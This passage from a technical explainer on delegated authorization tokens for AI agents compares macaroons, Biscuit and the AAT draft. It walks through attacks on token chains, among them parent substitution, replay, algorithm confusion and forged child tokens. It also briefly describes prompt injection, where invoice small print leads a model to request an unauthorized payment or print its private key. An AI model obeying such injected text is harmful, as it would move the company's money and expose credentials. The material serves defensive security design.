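| Make a new child of the root token, with a limit of 5,000 | The worker can't sign the token with the orchestrator's key |
| Make a child of its own token, with a limit of 5,000 | Its token allows no further delegation, and 5,000 exceeds 240 |

This protection depends on the worker and the orchestrator having different keys. If both run inside one program that signs everything with the same private key, the worker could present the root token alone and sign a payment of 5,000 to supplier C. Niyikiza recommends separate keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools. But this is only guidance for companies, and the AAT draft doesn't require the verifier to reject a chain in which the same key appears twice.

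Who generates the worker's key also matters. Birgisson and colleagues describe a public-key pattern in which the sender creates a new key pair, certifies the public key and gives the private key to the recipient. A sender that keeps a copy of the private key can later sign as the recipient. Under the AAT draft's procedure, the orchestrator needs only the worker's public key, so the worker can generate the pair itself and never reveal the private key.

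Older certificate systems could also make the verifier search for a chain of certificates. According to Birgisson and colleagues, some relied on a shared repository, and for SPKI/SDSI the worst-case search time grew with the cube of the repository's size. An AAT verifier doesn't have to search because it receives the tokens in order, from root to leaf.

### Comparing the three constructions

| | Macaroons | Biscuit | AAT draft |
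|---|---|---|---|
| Who can verify a token? | Anyone with the secret root key | Anyone with the root public key | Anyone with the trust anchor |
| Who can narrow it? | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with an unsealed copy | The holder of the private key it names, up to the maximum depth |
| Does a copied token work? | Yes, unless a caveat prevents it | Yes, by default | No, it also needs the holder's key |
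| What must the verifier compute? | One HMAC for the identifier and one per caveat, then a test of every caveat | One signature check per block and a final proof, then the rights and checks | One signature check per token, the parent hashes and subsumption checks, then the leaf constraints and proof of possession |

Macaroons require the least cryptographic work from the verifier. On a 2.33 GHz Intel Core 2 server, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC with SHA-256. With RSA, an older public-key algorithm, checking a signature took 27 microseconds, making one took 458, and generating a key pair took 54,000. They thought that in many cases this speed justified a design in which only the issuing service could verify a macaroon.

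This difference in speed matters less for agents. Checking an RSA signature took about ten times as long as checking an HMAC, but still far less time than a language model needs to choose its next action. The largest gap was in generating keys, because RSA has to search for large prime numbers. The AAT draft requires support for Ed25519, a newer algorithm that does not need this search.

A stronger argument for macaroons is that their narrowing rule is simple. Adding a caveat can't accidentally loosen the others, which rules out mistakes like the file-pattern one in the March version of the AAT draft. Biscuit also narrows by adding checks, but they are written in a variant of Datalog, a language for logical queries, so its verifier needs a Datalog evaluator.

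For the payment example, the choice between a shared key and a public-key design depends mainly on who runs the verifier. If one company runs both the root issuer and the payment service, a shared key may be acceptable. If a supplier's bank also has to check the tokens, a public-key design lets the bank do so without being able to issue them.

### Why a token must identify its parent

Even if nobody can remove a token from a chain, someone might combine genuine tokens that don't belong together. Niyikiza gives the example of one key that holds two parent tokens, A and B, for different tasks.

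Parent A is the root token from the example, which the root issuer signed for the accounts clerk's request. At 12:02, the root issuer signs parent B for a manager's month-end payments. Parent B names the same orchestrator key and has the same tools, limits, expiry and maximum depth as parent A. At 12:05, the orchestrator derives the worker's token from parent A.

Now suppose that tokens had no parent hash and the worker presented its token with parent B:

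- The orchestrator's signature would be valid, because both parents name the same key.
- The worker's token would be one delegation below parent B, as required.
- Its issue time of 12:05 and expiry of 12:10 would fit within parent B's lifetime.
- Its permissions would be narrower than parent B's.

The verifier would accept the chain. The worker still could not pay more than 240 or pay anyone except supplier B, but the payment would appear to belong to the manager's task. If the clerk reported invoice 102 as suspicious and the company cancelled parent A, the worker could still pay through parent B. If the manager had already approved the month-end payments, that approval might also cover a payment the manager had never seen.

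The parent hash prevents this substitution. The orchestrator computes a SHA-256 digest of parent A's encoded header and claims, the exact text that the root issuer signed, and stores it in the worker's token before signing that token. When the verifier computes the digest of parent B, it gets a different value and denies the request. Even if the two parents had the same permissions and times, their unique identifiers would give them different digests. The worker can't change the stored digest to match parent B because the orchestrator's signature covers it.

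Asor describes a similar attack in which someone presents a child token with a broader token as its supposed parent. This can make an invalid child look valid, though it doesn't raise the child's own limit. Suppose a fault in the orchestrator's software produces a child with a limit of 8,000 from parent A, which allows only 5,000. The verifier would reject the child under parent A. But if the same key also held a token for 10,000, a worker could present that token as the parent and get the child accepted. The parent hash also prevents this attack.

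The hash does not constrain the orchestrator in the same way, because an orchestrator that holds both parents can sign a separate child for the same worker under parent B. The hash shows which parent the orchestrator's key committed to, but not whether the orchestrator chose the right task.

Macaroons and Biscuit don't need a separate parent hash for this purpose. Each macaroon tag depends on the tag before it, and Biscuit generates a new key pair for every block, so a later block verifies only if it directly follows its own parent. An AAT chain would have similar protection if every parent token named a different key. The parent hash lets an orchestrator safely use one key for several tasks.

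A discharge obtained for one macaroon can be reused with another. Birgisson and colleagues describe a client that mistakenly sends its macaroons to a malicious service, which could then use the discharges to satisfy the same caveats in its own macaroons. To prevent this, the client ties each discharge to the macaroon it accompanies before sending them, for example by hashing their two tags together.

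### The splicing claim about OAuth Token Exchange

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya told the IETF's OAuth Working Group that a compromised agent could get a server to sign a false delegation history. The attached write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, covers a system where agents exchange tokens at a central server.

An agent sends this server a subject token, which represents the user, and an actor token, which identifies the agent that will act for the user. The server checks both and signs a new token. The new token's `act` claim identifies the current agent, with any earlier agents nested inside the claim.

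In Chhaya's example, Alice delegates to agent X, while Bob separately delegates to agent M, which delegates to agent N. Agent X then gives the server a token for Alice and a credential for agent N. Both are genuine, so the server signs this:

```
{
  "sub": "user-alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-N",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-X" }
  }
}
```

The token records a delegation from Alice to agent X and then to agent N, although agent N was supposed to work only for Bob. The Token Exchange standard does not require the server to check that the two inputs come from the same task.

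Chhaya's email and write-up describe the attacker's position differently. The email describes a compromised intermediary that submits mismatched tokens, while the write-up's summary describes an attacker who has two or more delegation tokens and recombines the `act` entries inside them. Taken literally, the summary's attack would fail because the server's signature covers the whole token, including its nested history. The detailed example doesn't copy any of Bob's history either, since agent M never appears in the result.

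The attacker needs a token for Alice that already records agent X, a valid credential for agent N, and a server that will combine them. To add agent N to the record, agent X has to steal agent N's credential or get agent N to cooperate. Chhaya calls the credential easy to get and suggests that the intermediary can log in as itself, but this would only give agent X a credential for agent X. If agent N cooperates, agent X has in fact passed Alice's authority to it, though perhaps without permission. The record is more clearly false if agent X stole the credential and agent N knows nothing about the request.

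The check is missing, but the claim is narrower than the summary suggests. The standard tells services to ignore earlier agents when they decide on access. Chhaya replies that companies still use these histories in audits, where a false entry could put the blame on the wrong agent. The example also affects more than the history, because agent N appears as the current agent, which services may take into account. The write-up argues from the standard's text and reports no test on a running server. Its "independent validation" came from two AI tools.

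One possible defence is `may_act`, an optional claim in the user's token that lists the agents allowed to act. On the mailing list, a participant working on a related OAuth draft agreed that the gap existed but doubted that such lists would be practical. The workers an orchestrator needs may not be clear until the task is under way, and a list of every possible worker could become very long.

In the reply, the participant proposed that the orchestrator return to the server once it has found a suitable worker. The server would check its policy or ask the user, and then issue a token meant for that worker. The participant also suggested checking that the subject token's audience, meaning its intended recipient, matches the agent identified in the actor token. If Alice's token were meant for agent X, the server would refuse to combine it with agent N's credential. The participant left open whether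 this check would be enough. It would not help if the intended worker were compromised.

Each holder in an AAT chain names the next key when it delegates, so the chain can also include workers that nobody knew about at the start. Agent X could name agent N's public key without asking agent N, but nobody could use the token without agent N's private key. An accepted request therefore shows that agent X's key signed the delegation and agent N's key signed the request. Niyikiza leaves each company to establish which person, service or organization controls each key.

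## How does a worker prove that it holds its key?

A worker gives proof of possession by signing each request with its private key, which it never sends.

Thefts of bearer tokens show why workers need to prove that they hold their keys. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) cites a high-profile theft involving the code-hosting service GitHub. In April 2022 GitHub disclosed that an attacker had stolen OAuth tokens issued to two outside services, Heroku and Travis CI, and used them to download data from dozens of organizations. If GitHub had required a signature from a key that the attacker lacked, the stolen tokens would have been useless. But an attacker who breaks into a service's servers may find the keys there too, so the protection depends on where the service keeps them.

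Agent systems expose tokens to theft in more places. Niyikiza notes that tokens pass through the model's context, tool results and messages between agents, where other components can read them.

### How the signature connects to the token

Under the AAT draft, the `cnf` claim contains the worker's whole public key. Asor puts only a digest of the key, called a thumbprint, in that claim. The worker then sends the public key with its proof, and the verifier checks that the key matches the thumbprint.

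To make a payment, the worker writes a short statement describing the call and signs it with its private key. It sends the verifier the call, the chain of tokens and the signed statement. The verifier checks the signature with the public key from the leaf token and compares the statement with the call. The verifier accepts the signature only if the rest of the chain is valid, since anyone can generate a key pair and write a token containing the public key.

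The token must also contain the right public key. Niyikiza recommends that the root issuer ask the orchestrator to sign with its private key before issuing the root token, but the procedure for child tokens has no such step. If an attacker replaced the worker's public key with their own on its way to the orchestrator, the orchestrator would sign a token for the attacker's key, and the attacker's proofs would be valid. The worker therefore needs to send its public key over a channel that the orchestrator trusts.

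### The proof for the payment of 240

The AAT draft's proof is a small JWT with these claims:

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `jti` | A fresh random identifier for this proof |
| `iat` | The time at which the worker made the proof |
| `aat_id` | The identifier of the leaf token |
| `aat_tool` | The tool that the worker is calling |
| `hta` | Every argument of the call, with its value |
| `aat_aud` | The verifier or service that the proof is for (optional) |

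At 12:06 the worker signs this proof, shown here with short identifiers and added line breaks:

```
{
  "aat_aud": "https://pay.example.com",
  "aat_id": "worker-token-102",
  "aat_tool": "pay_supplier",
  "hta": { "amount": 240, "supplier": "B" },
  "iat": 1791374760,
  "jti": "proof-8c1f"
}
```

The time is in seconds since the start of 1970, and this one is 12:06 UTC on 7 October 2026. If a machine between the worker and the verifier changes the amount in the call to 200, the call no longer matches the proof, and the verifier denies the call.

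This comparison needs a fixed way of writing JSON, because programs can write the same arguments differently. One might put the supplier before the amount, and another might write 240 as 240.0. The AAT draft requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which fixes the order of the names and the format of the numbers. The verifier converts the arguments it received to this form and checks that they match the signed ones byte for byte.

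The `aat_id` claim matters when a worker uses one key for several tokens. Suppose the worker has a second token, for the manager's month-end payments, that also allows a payment of 240 to supplier B. Without `aat_id`, someone who intercepted the proof could present it with the second token. DPoP, an OAuth standard by Fett and colleagues, prevents this by including a digest of the token in the proof. The digest is slightly stronger than `aat_id` because it identifies the exact token even if an issuer gives two tokens the same identifier.

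The AAT proof covers the tool call but not the whole web request. If the payment tool read the currency from a request header, for example, a machine relaying the request could change the currency without invalidating the proof.

### What a DPoP proof leaves out

Asor uses DPoP instead of defining a new kind of proof. A DPoP proof contains the request's HTTP method, such as GET or POST, and its web address, along with an identifier, a time and the token's digest. It does not cover the headers, the body, or any part of the address after a question mark. For the payment, a DPoP proof would show that the worker was making a POST request to the payment service, but not whom it was paying or how much.

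Fett and colleagues left these parts out deliberately, because two programs can write the same web request in slightly different ways and it is difficult to agree on one exact form to sign. They rely instead on TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, to protect the rest of the request. But TLS protects a request only between the two ends of a connection. Many companies run a gateway that decrypts incoming requests and forwards them, and a compromised gateway could change a request's body without invalidating the proof.

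This matters more when many tools share one web address. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, works this way over HTTP and puts the tool's name and arguments in the request body. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which a central server holds users' credentials for outside services and agents send every operation to a single address, `/exercise`. When the server verifies an agent's DPoP proof, it checks the method, the address and a value that the server supplied earlier.

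Suppose `read_invoice` and `pay_supplier` share an address and the verifier relies on DPoP. The worker signs a proof to read invoice 102, but a compromised gateway holds back the request. The gateway then uses the same token and proof to request a payment of 240 to supplier B. The method and address haven't changed, so the proof is valid, and the token permits the payment. The gateway can't pay 5,000 or pay supplier C, but it has made a payment that the worker might have refused after reading the invoice. The attack fails with the AAT draft's proof, because the worker signed `read_invoice` as the tool.

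Giving each tool its own address would prevent this switch but would leave the arguments unsigned. A company could also add the tool and arguments to its DPoP proofs, since Fett and colleagues allow extra claims. Workers and verifiers would then have to agree on names for those claims and on one way to write the arguments. The AAT draft already specifies both.

### Mutual TLS, message signatures and workload proof tokens

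In an ordinary TLS connection, only the server proves its identity. With mutual TLS, the worker also presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. OAuth's standard for this, RFC 8705, puts a digest of the certificate in the token, so the service can check that the token belongs to the program on the other end of the connection.

With mutual TLS, the worker signs once per connection, and the encryption then protects everything it sends, including the body. Fett and colleagues write that methods based on TLS can give strong protection against altered and replayed messages. This protection ends at any gateway that decrypts the connection, and the service behind it must rely on the gateway to report which certificate the worker used. Asor therefore allows mutual TLS only where the company controls the whole connection. Mutual TLS also doesn't sign individual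 payments, so an auditor has no payment signature to check later.

HTTP Message Signatures, defined in RFC 9421, let the signer choose which parts of a request to sign. To cover the body, the worker includes a header with the body's digest and signs that header. The signature then protects the supplier and the amount in the body, even when several tools share an address. The verifier must check which parts the worker signed, because a valid signature may cover only the method and address.

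The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) working group is developing ways for programs, which it calls workloads, to identify themselves to each other. *Workload Proof Token (WPT)* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2025), a slide deck for the group, shows the WPT format alongside mutual TLS and HTTP Message Signatures. According to *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (IETF, 2026), a program has a certificate for connection-level protocols and an identity token for application-level ones.

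A program can use a Workload Proof Token to prove that it holds the key named in its identity token. The example in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) contains the recipient's address, an expiry time, an identifier and a digest of the identity token. It can also contain digests of other tokens in the request, which ties them to the same proof. Campbell and Schwenkschuster warn that the token leaves major parts of the request unprotected, so it does not protect against a malicious machine in the middle. Sweeney chose DPoP over this format because short-lived agents may run outside any system that uses WIMSE identities.

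| Kind of proof | What the worker signs | Does the signature cover the supplier and amount? |
|---|---|---|
| AAT draft | The tool, its arguments, the token's identifier, the time and, optionally, the recipient | Yes |
| DPoP | The method, the address without its query, the token's digest and the time | No |
| Mutual TLS | The opening exchange of the connection | No, but encryption protects them as far as the connection reaches |
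| HTTP Message Signatures | The parts that the worker chooses | Yes, if they include the body's digest |
| Workload Proof Token | The recipient, the expiry time and digests of tokens | No |

### Using the same proof twice

Someone who copies the worker's entire request can resend it unchanged. If the verifier accepts the copy, supplier B receives another 240. A signature alone can't prevent this attack, called a replay, because the copied signature is genuine.

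A time limit makes replay harder. The AAT draft recommends accepting a proof only if its time is within 30 seconds of the verifier's clock, in either direction, to allow for clocks that disagree. A verifier would accept a proof stamped 12:06:00 from 12:05:30 to 12:06:30, a 60-second window. A thief has 30 seconds from the moment of signing to replay the proof if both clocks are right, and the full 60 if the worker's clock is 30 seconds fast. For cloud servers with well-synchronized clocks, Niyikiza suggests a tolerance of 5 to 10 seconds.

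A program can send many copies of a request in even 5 seconds. Niyikiza considers a time limit sufficient only for calls that read data and do no harm if repeated. A request to read a confidential invoice needs more protection than a time limit, because whoever replays the request may also receive the reply.

For payments, the AAT draft requires the verifier to record each proof's identifier and reject any proof that reuses one. The verifier can keep this record small by deleting the identifiers of expired proofs. With a tolerance of 30 seconds, a proof's timestamp can be at most 30 seconds ahead of the verifier's clock, and the proof expires 30 seconds after its timestamp. The verifier can therefore delete the identifier 60 seconds after accepting the proof. Fett and colleagues advise servers to reject very long identifiers or store only their digests, so that an attacker can't fill up the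 server's memory.

All verifiers that could accept the same proof need to share the record. If a payment service ran ten copies of its verifier behind one address and each kept a separate record, an attacker could use one proof for ten payments, or 2,400 in total. Each verifier must also look up the identifier and record it in a single step, because otherwise two verifiers could look at the same moment and both find nothing.

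Niyikiza leaves the design of this shared record to each company. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that strict single use isn't always feasible when several servers behind one address share no data. A shared record also reduces the benefit of offline checking, because the verifier can still check the chain without contacting anyone but has to consult the record before it permits a payment.

Verifiers at different organizations are less likely to share a record. Suppose the company's payment service and a supplier's bank both accept the worker's chain and both have a tool called `pay_supplier`. Someone could copy a proof sent to the payment service and present it to the bank. The audience claim, `aat_aud`, prevents this if the bank requires the claim, because the proof names the payment service. Niyikiza recommends requiring it in such cases. The claim doesn't help with the ten copies of one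 verifier, since they all have the same name.

A verifier must get its own name from a trusted source, such as its configuration. Campbell and Schwenkschuster warn against using the request's `Host` header, which names the server the sender wants to reach. An attacker with a proof for the payment service could write that service's name in the header and send the request to the bank. If the bank compared the proof with the header, the two would match.

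Rejecting used proofs doesn't prevent accidental double payments. If a payment succeeds but the network loses the reply, the worker may try again. It must make a new proof with a new identifier, so the verifier treats the second attempt as a new payment. For high-value operations, Niyikiza recommends that the application also guard against duplicates. The worker could send the same reference with each attempt at a payment, and the payment tool could ignore any reference it had already processed. In the example, the root token would have to name this argument, perhaps with a `wildcard` constraint, because closed-world mode forbids unnamed arguments.

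### Proofs made in advance

The signer chooses the timestamp in a proof. An attacker who controls the worker at 12:05 could therefore make proofs stamped 12:07, 12:08 and 12:09 and send them to another machine, without learning the private key. Each proof would become usable near its stated time, even if the company had shut the worker down at 12:06.

Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a work computer and uses them later on another machine, which bypasses the bank's audit controls. Such a request shows that the sender has a proof, but not that the sender has the key.

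As a defence, DPoP lets the server supply a nonce, an unpredictable value that the client must include in its proof. An attacker can't prepare a proof for a nonce that the server hasn't issued yet. A client that doesn't have a current nonce needs an extra exchange of messages to get one.

The AAT draft's proof has no nonce claim. The draft relies instead on the leaf token's expiry, which in the example makes any prepared proof useless after 12:10. Each prepared proof also covers only one tool with one set of arguments, so the attacker has to decide in advance what to request.

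### Where the private key should be

The model never needs the private key, because it only produces the tool call, and the ordinary code that sends the call can build and sign the proof. If the key were in the model's context, injected text could get the model to print it. The worker's tools should not be able to read the key from a file either, because tool results also enter the context.

It is safer to keep the key in a separate process or a hardware security module that makes signatures but never reveals the key. Fett and colleagues explain that an attacker who runs code inside the client can't take the key but can still request signatures while the client is online. Shutting down the worker then stops the attacker from making new proofs, whereas an attacker with a copy of the key could continue making them.

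Ideally, the signing process would accept only a description of a tool call and build the proof itself. Under the AAT draft, an agent signs both proofs and child tokens with the same private key, so if the orchestrator's signing process signed any data it received, an attacker could have it sign a new token that names the attacker's key.

The worker also shouldn't share its key with the orchestrator, because a valid proof then wouldn't show which of them requested the payment. In the WIMSE design, Campbell and Schwenkschuster require a different key for each workload identity and advise against using that key for other purposes. Sweeney has each agent generate a key pair when it starts and recommends a new pair for each session.

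The central server never gives its stored credentials to an agent, so an attacker who compromises an agent can't steal them from it. Sweeney also argues that this leaves a compromised agent with nothing worth stealing, but the agent still has its own private key and delegation token. Someone who copied both could send requests through the server until the token expired or the user revoked it.

Proof of possession stops a thief who has copied only the token, but it doesn't stop injected text from changing what the worker signs. If the small print on invoice 102 leads the model to request a payment of 5,000 to supplier C, even a hardware module will sign a valid proof for that payment, and only the token's constraints can block it.

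## How does a verifier check the full chain?

The constraints in the worker's token can block a payment to supplier C only if the verifier has reason to trust that token. The worker itself supplies it, and the orchestrator signed it with a key that is not in the verifier's configuration. The verifier starts with only the trust anchor. As it works down the chain, each token it verifies gives it the key for checking the next signature:

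```
Trust anchor        verifies  root token,      which names the orchestrator's key
Orchestrator's key  verifies  worker's token,  which names the worker's key
Worker's key        verifies  proof for the payment
```

### The algorithm

The steps below follow the order of the AAT draft's algorithm, though Niyikiza groups them into eight. The verifier receives the chain from root to leaf, the requested tool and arguments, and the proof of possession. It denies the request as soon as any check fails. Each step is listed with what an attacker could do if the verifier skipped it.

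1. **Size limits.** The verifier denies an empty chain, a token that is too large, or a chain that is too large in total. The recommended limits are 64 KiB per token and 256 KiB per chain. It also denies a chain in which two tokens have the same identifier. Without size limits, anyone could use up the verifier's memory with huge tokens, because this step comes before any signature check.
2. **Root signature.** The trust anchor must verify the first token. Without this check, anyone could generate a key pair and sign a root token for any amount.
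3. **Root claims.** The root token must have depth 0 and no parent hash. It must not have expired, and its whole lifetime must not exceed the verifier's limit, for which the recommended value is 90 days. Without the expiry check, a root token from last month would still work. Without the first two checks, a delegated token could pass as a root token if the root issuer had signed both with the same key, and the verifier would never see the limits above it.
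4. **Signer.** For each parent and child, the key in the parent's `cnf` claim must verify the child. The child's issuer must also be the digest of that key. Without the signature check, anyone who had read a parent token could write a child for it.
5. **Depth.** The child's depth must be one more than its parent's and within the maximum in both tokens. The child can't raise that maximum. Without this step, the worker could delegate its permission even though the orchestrator had ruled that out.
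6. **Expiry.** No child may have expired, outlast its parent, or have an earlier time of issue. If the verifier looked only at the leaf, an orchestrator could sign a child at 12:59 that lasted until next year.
7. **Subsumption.** The child's permissions must fit within its parent's. Without this check, the orchestrator could turn its limit of 5,000 into 1,000,000, because the verifier tests the call only against the leaf.
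8. **Parent hash.** The digest in the child must match its parent. Without it, someone could move a child to another parent that names the same key, as with the clerk's and the manager's payments.
9. **Requested call.** The leaf token must permit the tool with exactly these arguments. Without this check, a worker with a valid token for 240 could pay any amount.
10. **Proof of possession.** The key in the leaf token must verify a recent proof for this token, tool and set of arguments. Without it, anyone with a copy of the chain could make the payment.

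Some of these checks overlap. In step 6, the verifier compares the expiry times of parent and child, and it also checks every token against the clock. The clock check alone would stop the child that lasts until next year, but only at 13:00, when the root token expires. Comparing the expiry times lets the verifier reject the child before then. The AAT draft also has the verifier confirm that the number of tokens equals the leaf's depth plus one. This already follows from steps 3 and 5, but Niyikiza includes it as an extra defence against badly assembled chains.

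The verifier has to compare every neighbouring pair of tokens in the chain. Suppose the orchestrator had let the worker delegate, and the worker signed a child token for 5,000. If the verifier compared only the leaf with the root, the child would pass, because the root token also allows 5,000. The increase shows only in the link from the worker's 240 to the child's 5,000. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), a third Internet-Draft on delegation, also has the verifier check every link and reject the chain if any link breaks the rules.

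The ten steps omit the record of used proofs that prevents replay. A verifier that implements only these steps would accept the same payment twice within the time window.

### Reading a token before trusting it

The verifier must check each signature on the encoded text before it reads the claims inside. Otherwise an attacker without any valid key could send JSON designed to crash or overload the parser. Step 1 is an exception because the verifier reads the identifiers before checking any signatures. Niyikiza permits the verifier to extract only that field and requires it to treat the value as untrusted until the signature passes.

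A holder with a valid key can still send a token that takes excessive computation to check. Constraints can contain other constraints, and checking very deep nesting could exhaust the verifier's resources. The AAT draft recommends a limit of 32 levels. A holder could also target the search that pairs parent and child clauses in `all` constraints. With twelve clauses in both parent and child, the simple version of this search may try about 479 million arrangements before it fails. Niyikiza mentions a faster matching algorithm but leaves it optional.

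When a JSON object repeats a name, some programs keep the first entry and others keep the last. Suppose a worker that may delegate signs a child token whose amount constraint has two `max` entries, 240 and then 5,000. If the code for step 7 used the first and the code for step 9 used the last, the child would pass as a token for 240 and then permit 5,000. Asor therefore has verifiers reject any token that repeats a name within the same JSON object. The AAT draft states this rule only for tool names.

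### The payment of 240

At 12:06 the worker sends the root token, its own token, a call to pay 240 to supplier B, and the proof from the previous section. The verifier finds the following:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Size limits | Two small tokens with different identifiers |
| 2. Root signature | The trust anchor verifies the root token |
| 3. Root claims | Depth 0, no parent hash, a lifetime of one hour, valid until 13:00 |
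| 4. Signer | The orchestrator's key verifies the worker's token, and its digest matches the issuer |
| 5. Depth | 1 is one more than 0 and within both maximums, and the worker's maximum of 1 is below the root's 2 |
| 6. Expiry | 12:10 is still in the future and earlier than 13:00; the issue time of 12:05 is later than 12:00 |
| 7. Subsumption | The tools and argument names match, and every constraint is equal or tighter |
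| 8. Parent hash | The digest of the root token matches the one in the worker's token |
| 9. Requested call | Supplier B is the permitted supplier, and 240 is within the range from 0 to 240 |
| 10. Proof of possession | The worker's key verifies a current proof for this call and this token |

The verifier has no record of this proof, so it forwards the call to the payment tool.

### Three requests that the verifier refuses

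Suppose the worker presents the same two tokens but asks to pay supplier B 900, and signs a correct proof for that amount. The chain is genuine, so steps 1 to 8 pass as before. Step 9 fails because the verifier tests the call against the leaf token's limit of 240, not the root token's limit of 5,000.

**The orchestrator's token.** The worker leaves out its own token, presents only the root token, and asks to pay supplier C 5,000. Steps 1 to 3 pass. Steps 4 to 8 compare parents with children, so they have nothing to check. Step 9 passes because the root token is now the leaf and permits the payment. Only step 10 stops the request, because the root token names the orchestrator's key and the worker can't sign with it.

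Neil Madden asked about this attack on the OAuth mailing list. He wanted to know what stopped a worker from replaying the root token, since parent tokens remain valid after delegation and only the leaf seemed to require proof of possession. Niyikiza answered that every token names a key, and that whichever token comes last in the presented chain needs a proof from its own key. He agreed that the draft should state this more clearly.

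Suppose the worker writes and signs a child of its own token, and the child permits 5,000 to supplier C. The chain now has three tokens. The first pair passes every check. The second pair passes step 4, because the worker's token names the worker's key and that key signed the child. It fails step 5, because the child has depth 2 and the orchestrator set the maximum to 1. If the orchestrator had left the maximum at 2, the request would have failed at step 7 instead, because 5,000 is above 240.

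| Request | Chain presented | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay supplier B 900 | Root token, worker's token | 9. Requested call |
| Pay supplier C 5,000 with the orchestrator's token | Root token | 10. Proof of possession |
| Pay supplier C 5,000 with a new child token | Root token, worker's token, new child | 5. Depth |

### Why the parent must name the signer

The worker could also try to create its new child token directly under the root token. It has the root token's text, so it generates a fresh key pair and writes a token with depth 1, an expiry of 13:00, and permission to pay supplier C up to 5,000. It puts its own public key in the `cnf` claim, uses the root token's digest as the parent hash, and signs the result with the fresh private key.

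If a verifier checked only that each signature was valid under some key, the false token would pass that check. Its depth, expiry and permissions would also be within the root token's limits, and its parent hash would match, because computing a hash requires no secret. The worker could then sign a proof with its own key, and the verifier would allow the payment of 5,000.

The worker would then regain all of the root token's permissions, and anyone else who found a copy of that token could gain them too. Step 4 prevents this by requiring the signature to match the orchestrator's key, which the root token names. A safe chain needs both the parent hash, which identifies a child's parent, and the signature, which shows that the parent's holder agreed to create the child.

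Version 01 of Asor's Agent Delegation Chain draft, the latest at the start of October 2026, omits this requirement. Its verification algorithm checks every token's signature and requires the root token to verify under a trusted root key, but doesn't specify which key must verify the tokens after it. No later step checks that the holder of a parent token signed its child.

The verifier may not have the public key it needs to check the orchestrator's signature, because Asor's tokens contain only key thumbprints, and a verifier can't check a signature with a thumbprint. The worker sends its full key with its proof, but the orchestrator doesn't sign a proof for the worker's request, so the verifier would have to get the orchestrator's key from somewhere else. One solution would be to include the signer's public key with each child token and require the key's thumbprint to match the one in the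 parent token.

The Agent Delegation Chain draft is supposed to converge with the AAT draft, so Asor probably intends the same rule, and existing software may already enforce it. But a programmer who followed the steps literally could build a verifier that accepts the worker's false token. The published list of test cases might not reveal the mistake, because it doesn't mention a child with the wrong signer. The cases it does cover include widened permissions, substituted parents, excessive depth and late expiry.

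### Algorithm confusion

A JWT's header names the algorithm for checking its signature. If the verifier uses whatever algorithm the header names, an attacker can choose how the verifier checks a forged token.

The easiest attack uses `none`, the JWT algorithm name for unsigned tokens. The attacker writes a root token with `none` in the header and leaves the signature empty. A careless verifier then accepts the token without checking a signature. Niyikiza requires verifiers to always reject `none`.

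Another attack exploits the difference between public-key signatures and keyed hashes. Suppose the trust anchor is an RSA public key, and the verifier's software has one function for checking tokens, which takes a key and reads the algorithm from the header. The attacker does the following:

1. Writes a root token for any amount and sets the algorithm to HS256, an HMAC.
2. Computes the HMAC over the token, using the text of the RSA public key as the secret.
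3. Sends the token to the verifier.

The verifier reads HS256 from the header and computes an HMAC with the key it has, which is the same public key the attacker used to sign the token. The result matches the token's signature, so the verifier accepts a token that the root issuer never signed. The attacker needs no secret because the trust anchor is public.

To prevent this, the verifier keeps its own list of permitted algorithms and checks that the one in the header fits the type of key (an RSA key never fits HS256). The verifier must check every token and the proof this way. A strong signature on the leaf doesn't make up for a weak one higher up, because an attacker who forges a token in the middle of the chain can name their own key in it and sign everything below it correctly.

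### Depth limits

Both drafts store the maximum depth in a claim called `del_max_depth`, but they count differently. In the AAT draft, the claim is the highest depth a token may have. The root has depth 0, so a maximum of 3 allows depths 0, 1, 2 and 3. Asor defines it as the maximum length of the chain and requires the last token's depth to be less than that, so a maximum of 3 allows only depths 0, 1 and 2.

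| Token | Depth | AAT draft, maximum 3 | Agent Delegation Chain draft, maximum 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| First child | 1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Second child | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Third child | 3 | Allowed | Denied |

The Agent Delegation Chain draft and the AAT draft both propose adding the name to the same public registry of JWT claims. A company that switched from the first draft to the second and kept its numbers would allow one more delegation than before. Switching the other way with the same numbers would break some legitimate chains.

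The drafts also differ in how they treat a maximum that an orchestrator has lowered. An AAT verifier compares each child's depth with its parent's maximum. This is how the worker's maximum of 1 stopped the new token in the third refused request. Asor's verifier compares the length of the chain only with the root token's maximum. An orchestrator can write a lower maximum into the worker's token, and the subsumption rules stop later tokens from raising it, but no verification step enforces it. Under Asor's draft as written, an orchestrator therefore can't stop a worker from delegating further while the root's maximum still allows it.

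A depth limit keeps long chains from overloading the verifier. According to Niyikiza, it also limits how many holders' choices the verifier has to trust, since every extra delegation adds a holder. A compromised holder in the middle of the chain can narrow a permission to suit the attacker. For example, it can turn the orchestrator's permission to pay suppliers A, B or C up to 5,000 into "pay supplier C exactly 5,000". This is a valid narrowing, so the verifier can't reject it.

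If the limit is too low for a worker to delegate part of its task to another program, its developers may let both programs use the same token and key. Niyikiza therefore recommends some margin but gives no general number, while Asor suggests a low maximum, such as 5. Neither draft limits how many children one parent can have. With the root's maximum of 2 in the example, an orchestrator could create tokens for ten workers and let each worker create ten more, making 111 tokens including the root. Asor leaves this limit to the issuing infrastructure, but an orchestrator that creates tokens locally doesn't use it.

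### How long verification takes

The AAT draft gives no timings for its algorithm. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) measures a related design, the Agent Identity Protocol, which has two token formats.

The compact format is a signed JWT for a single hop, such as one agent calling one tool. It specifies the issuer, recipient, permitted tools, budget, maximum depth and expiry.

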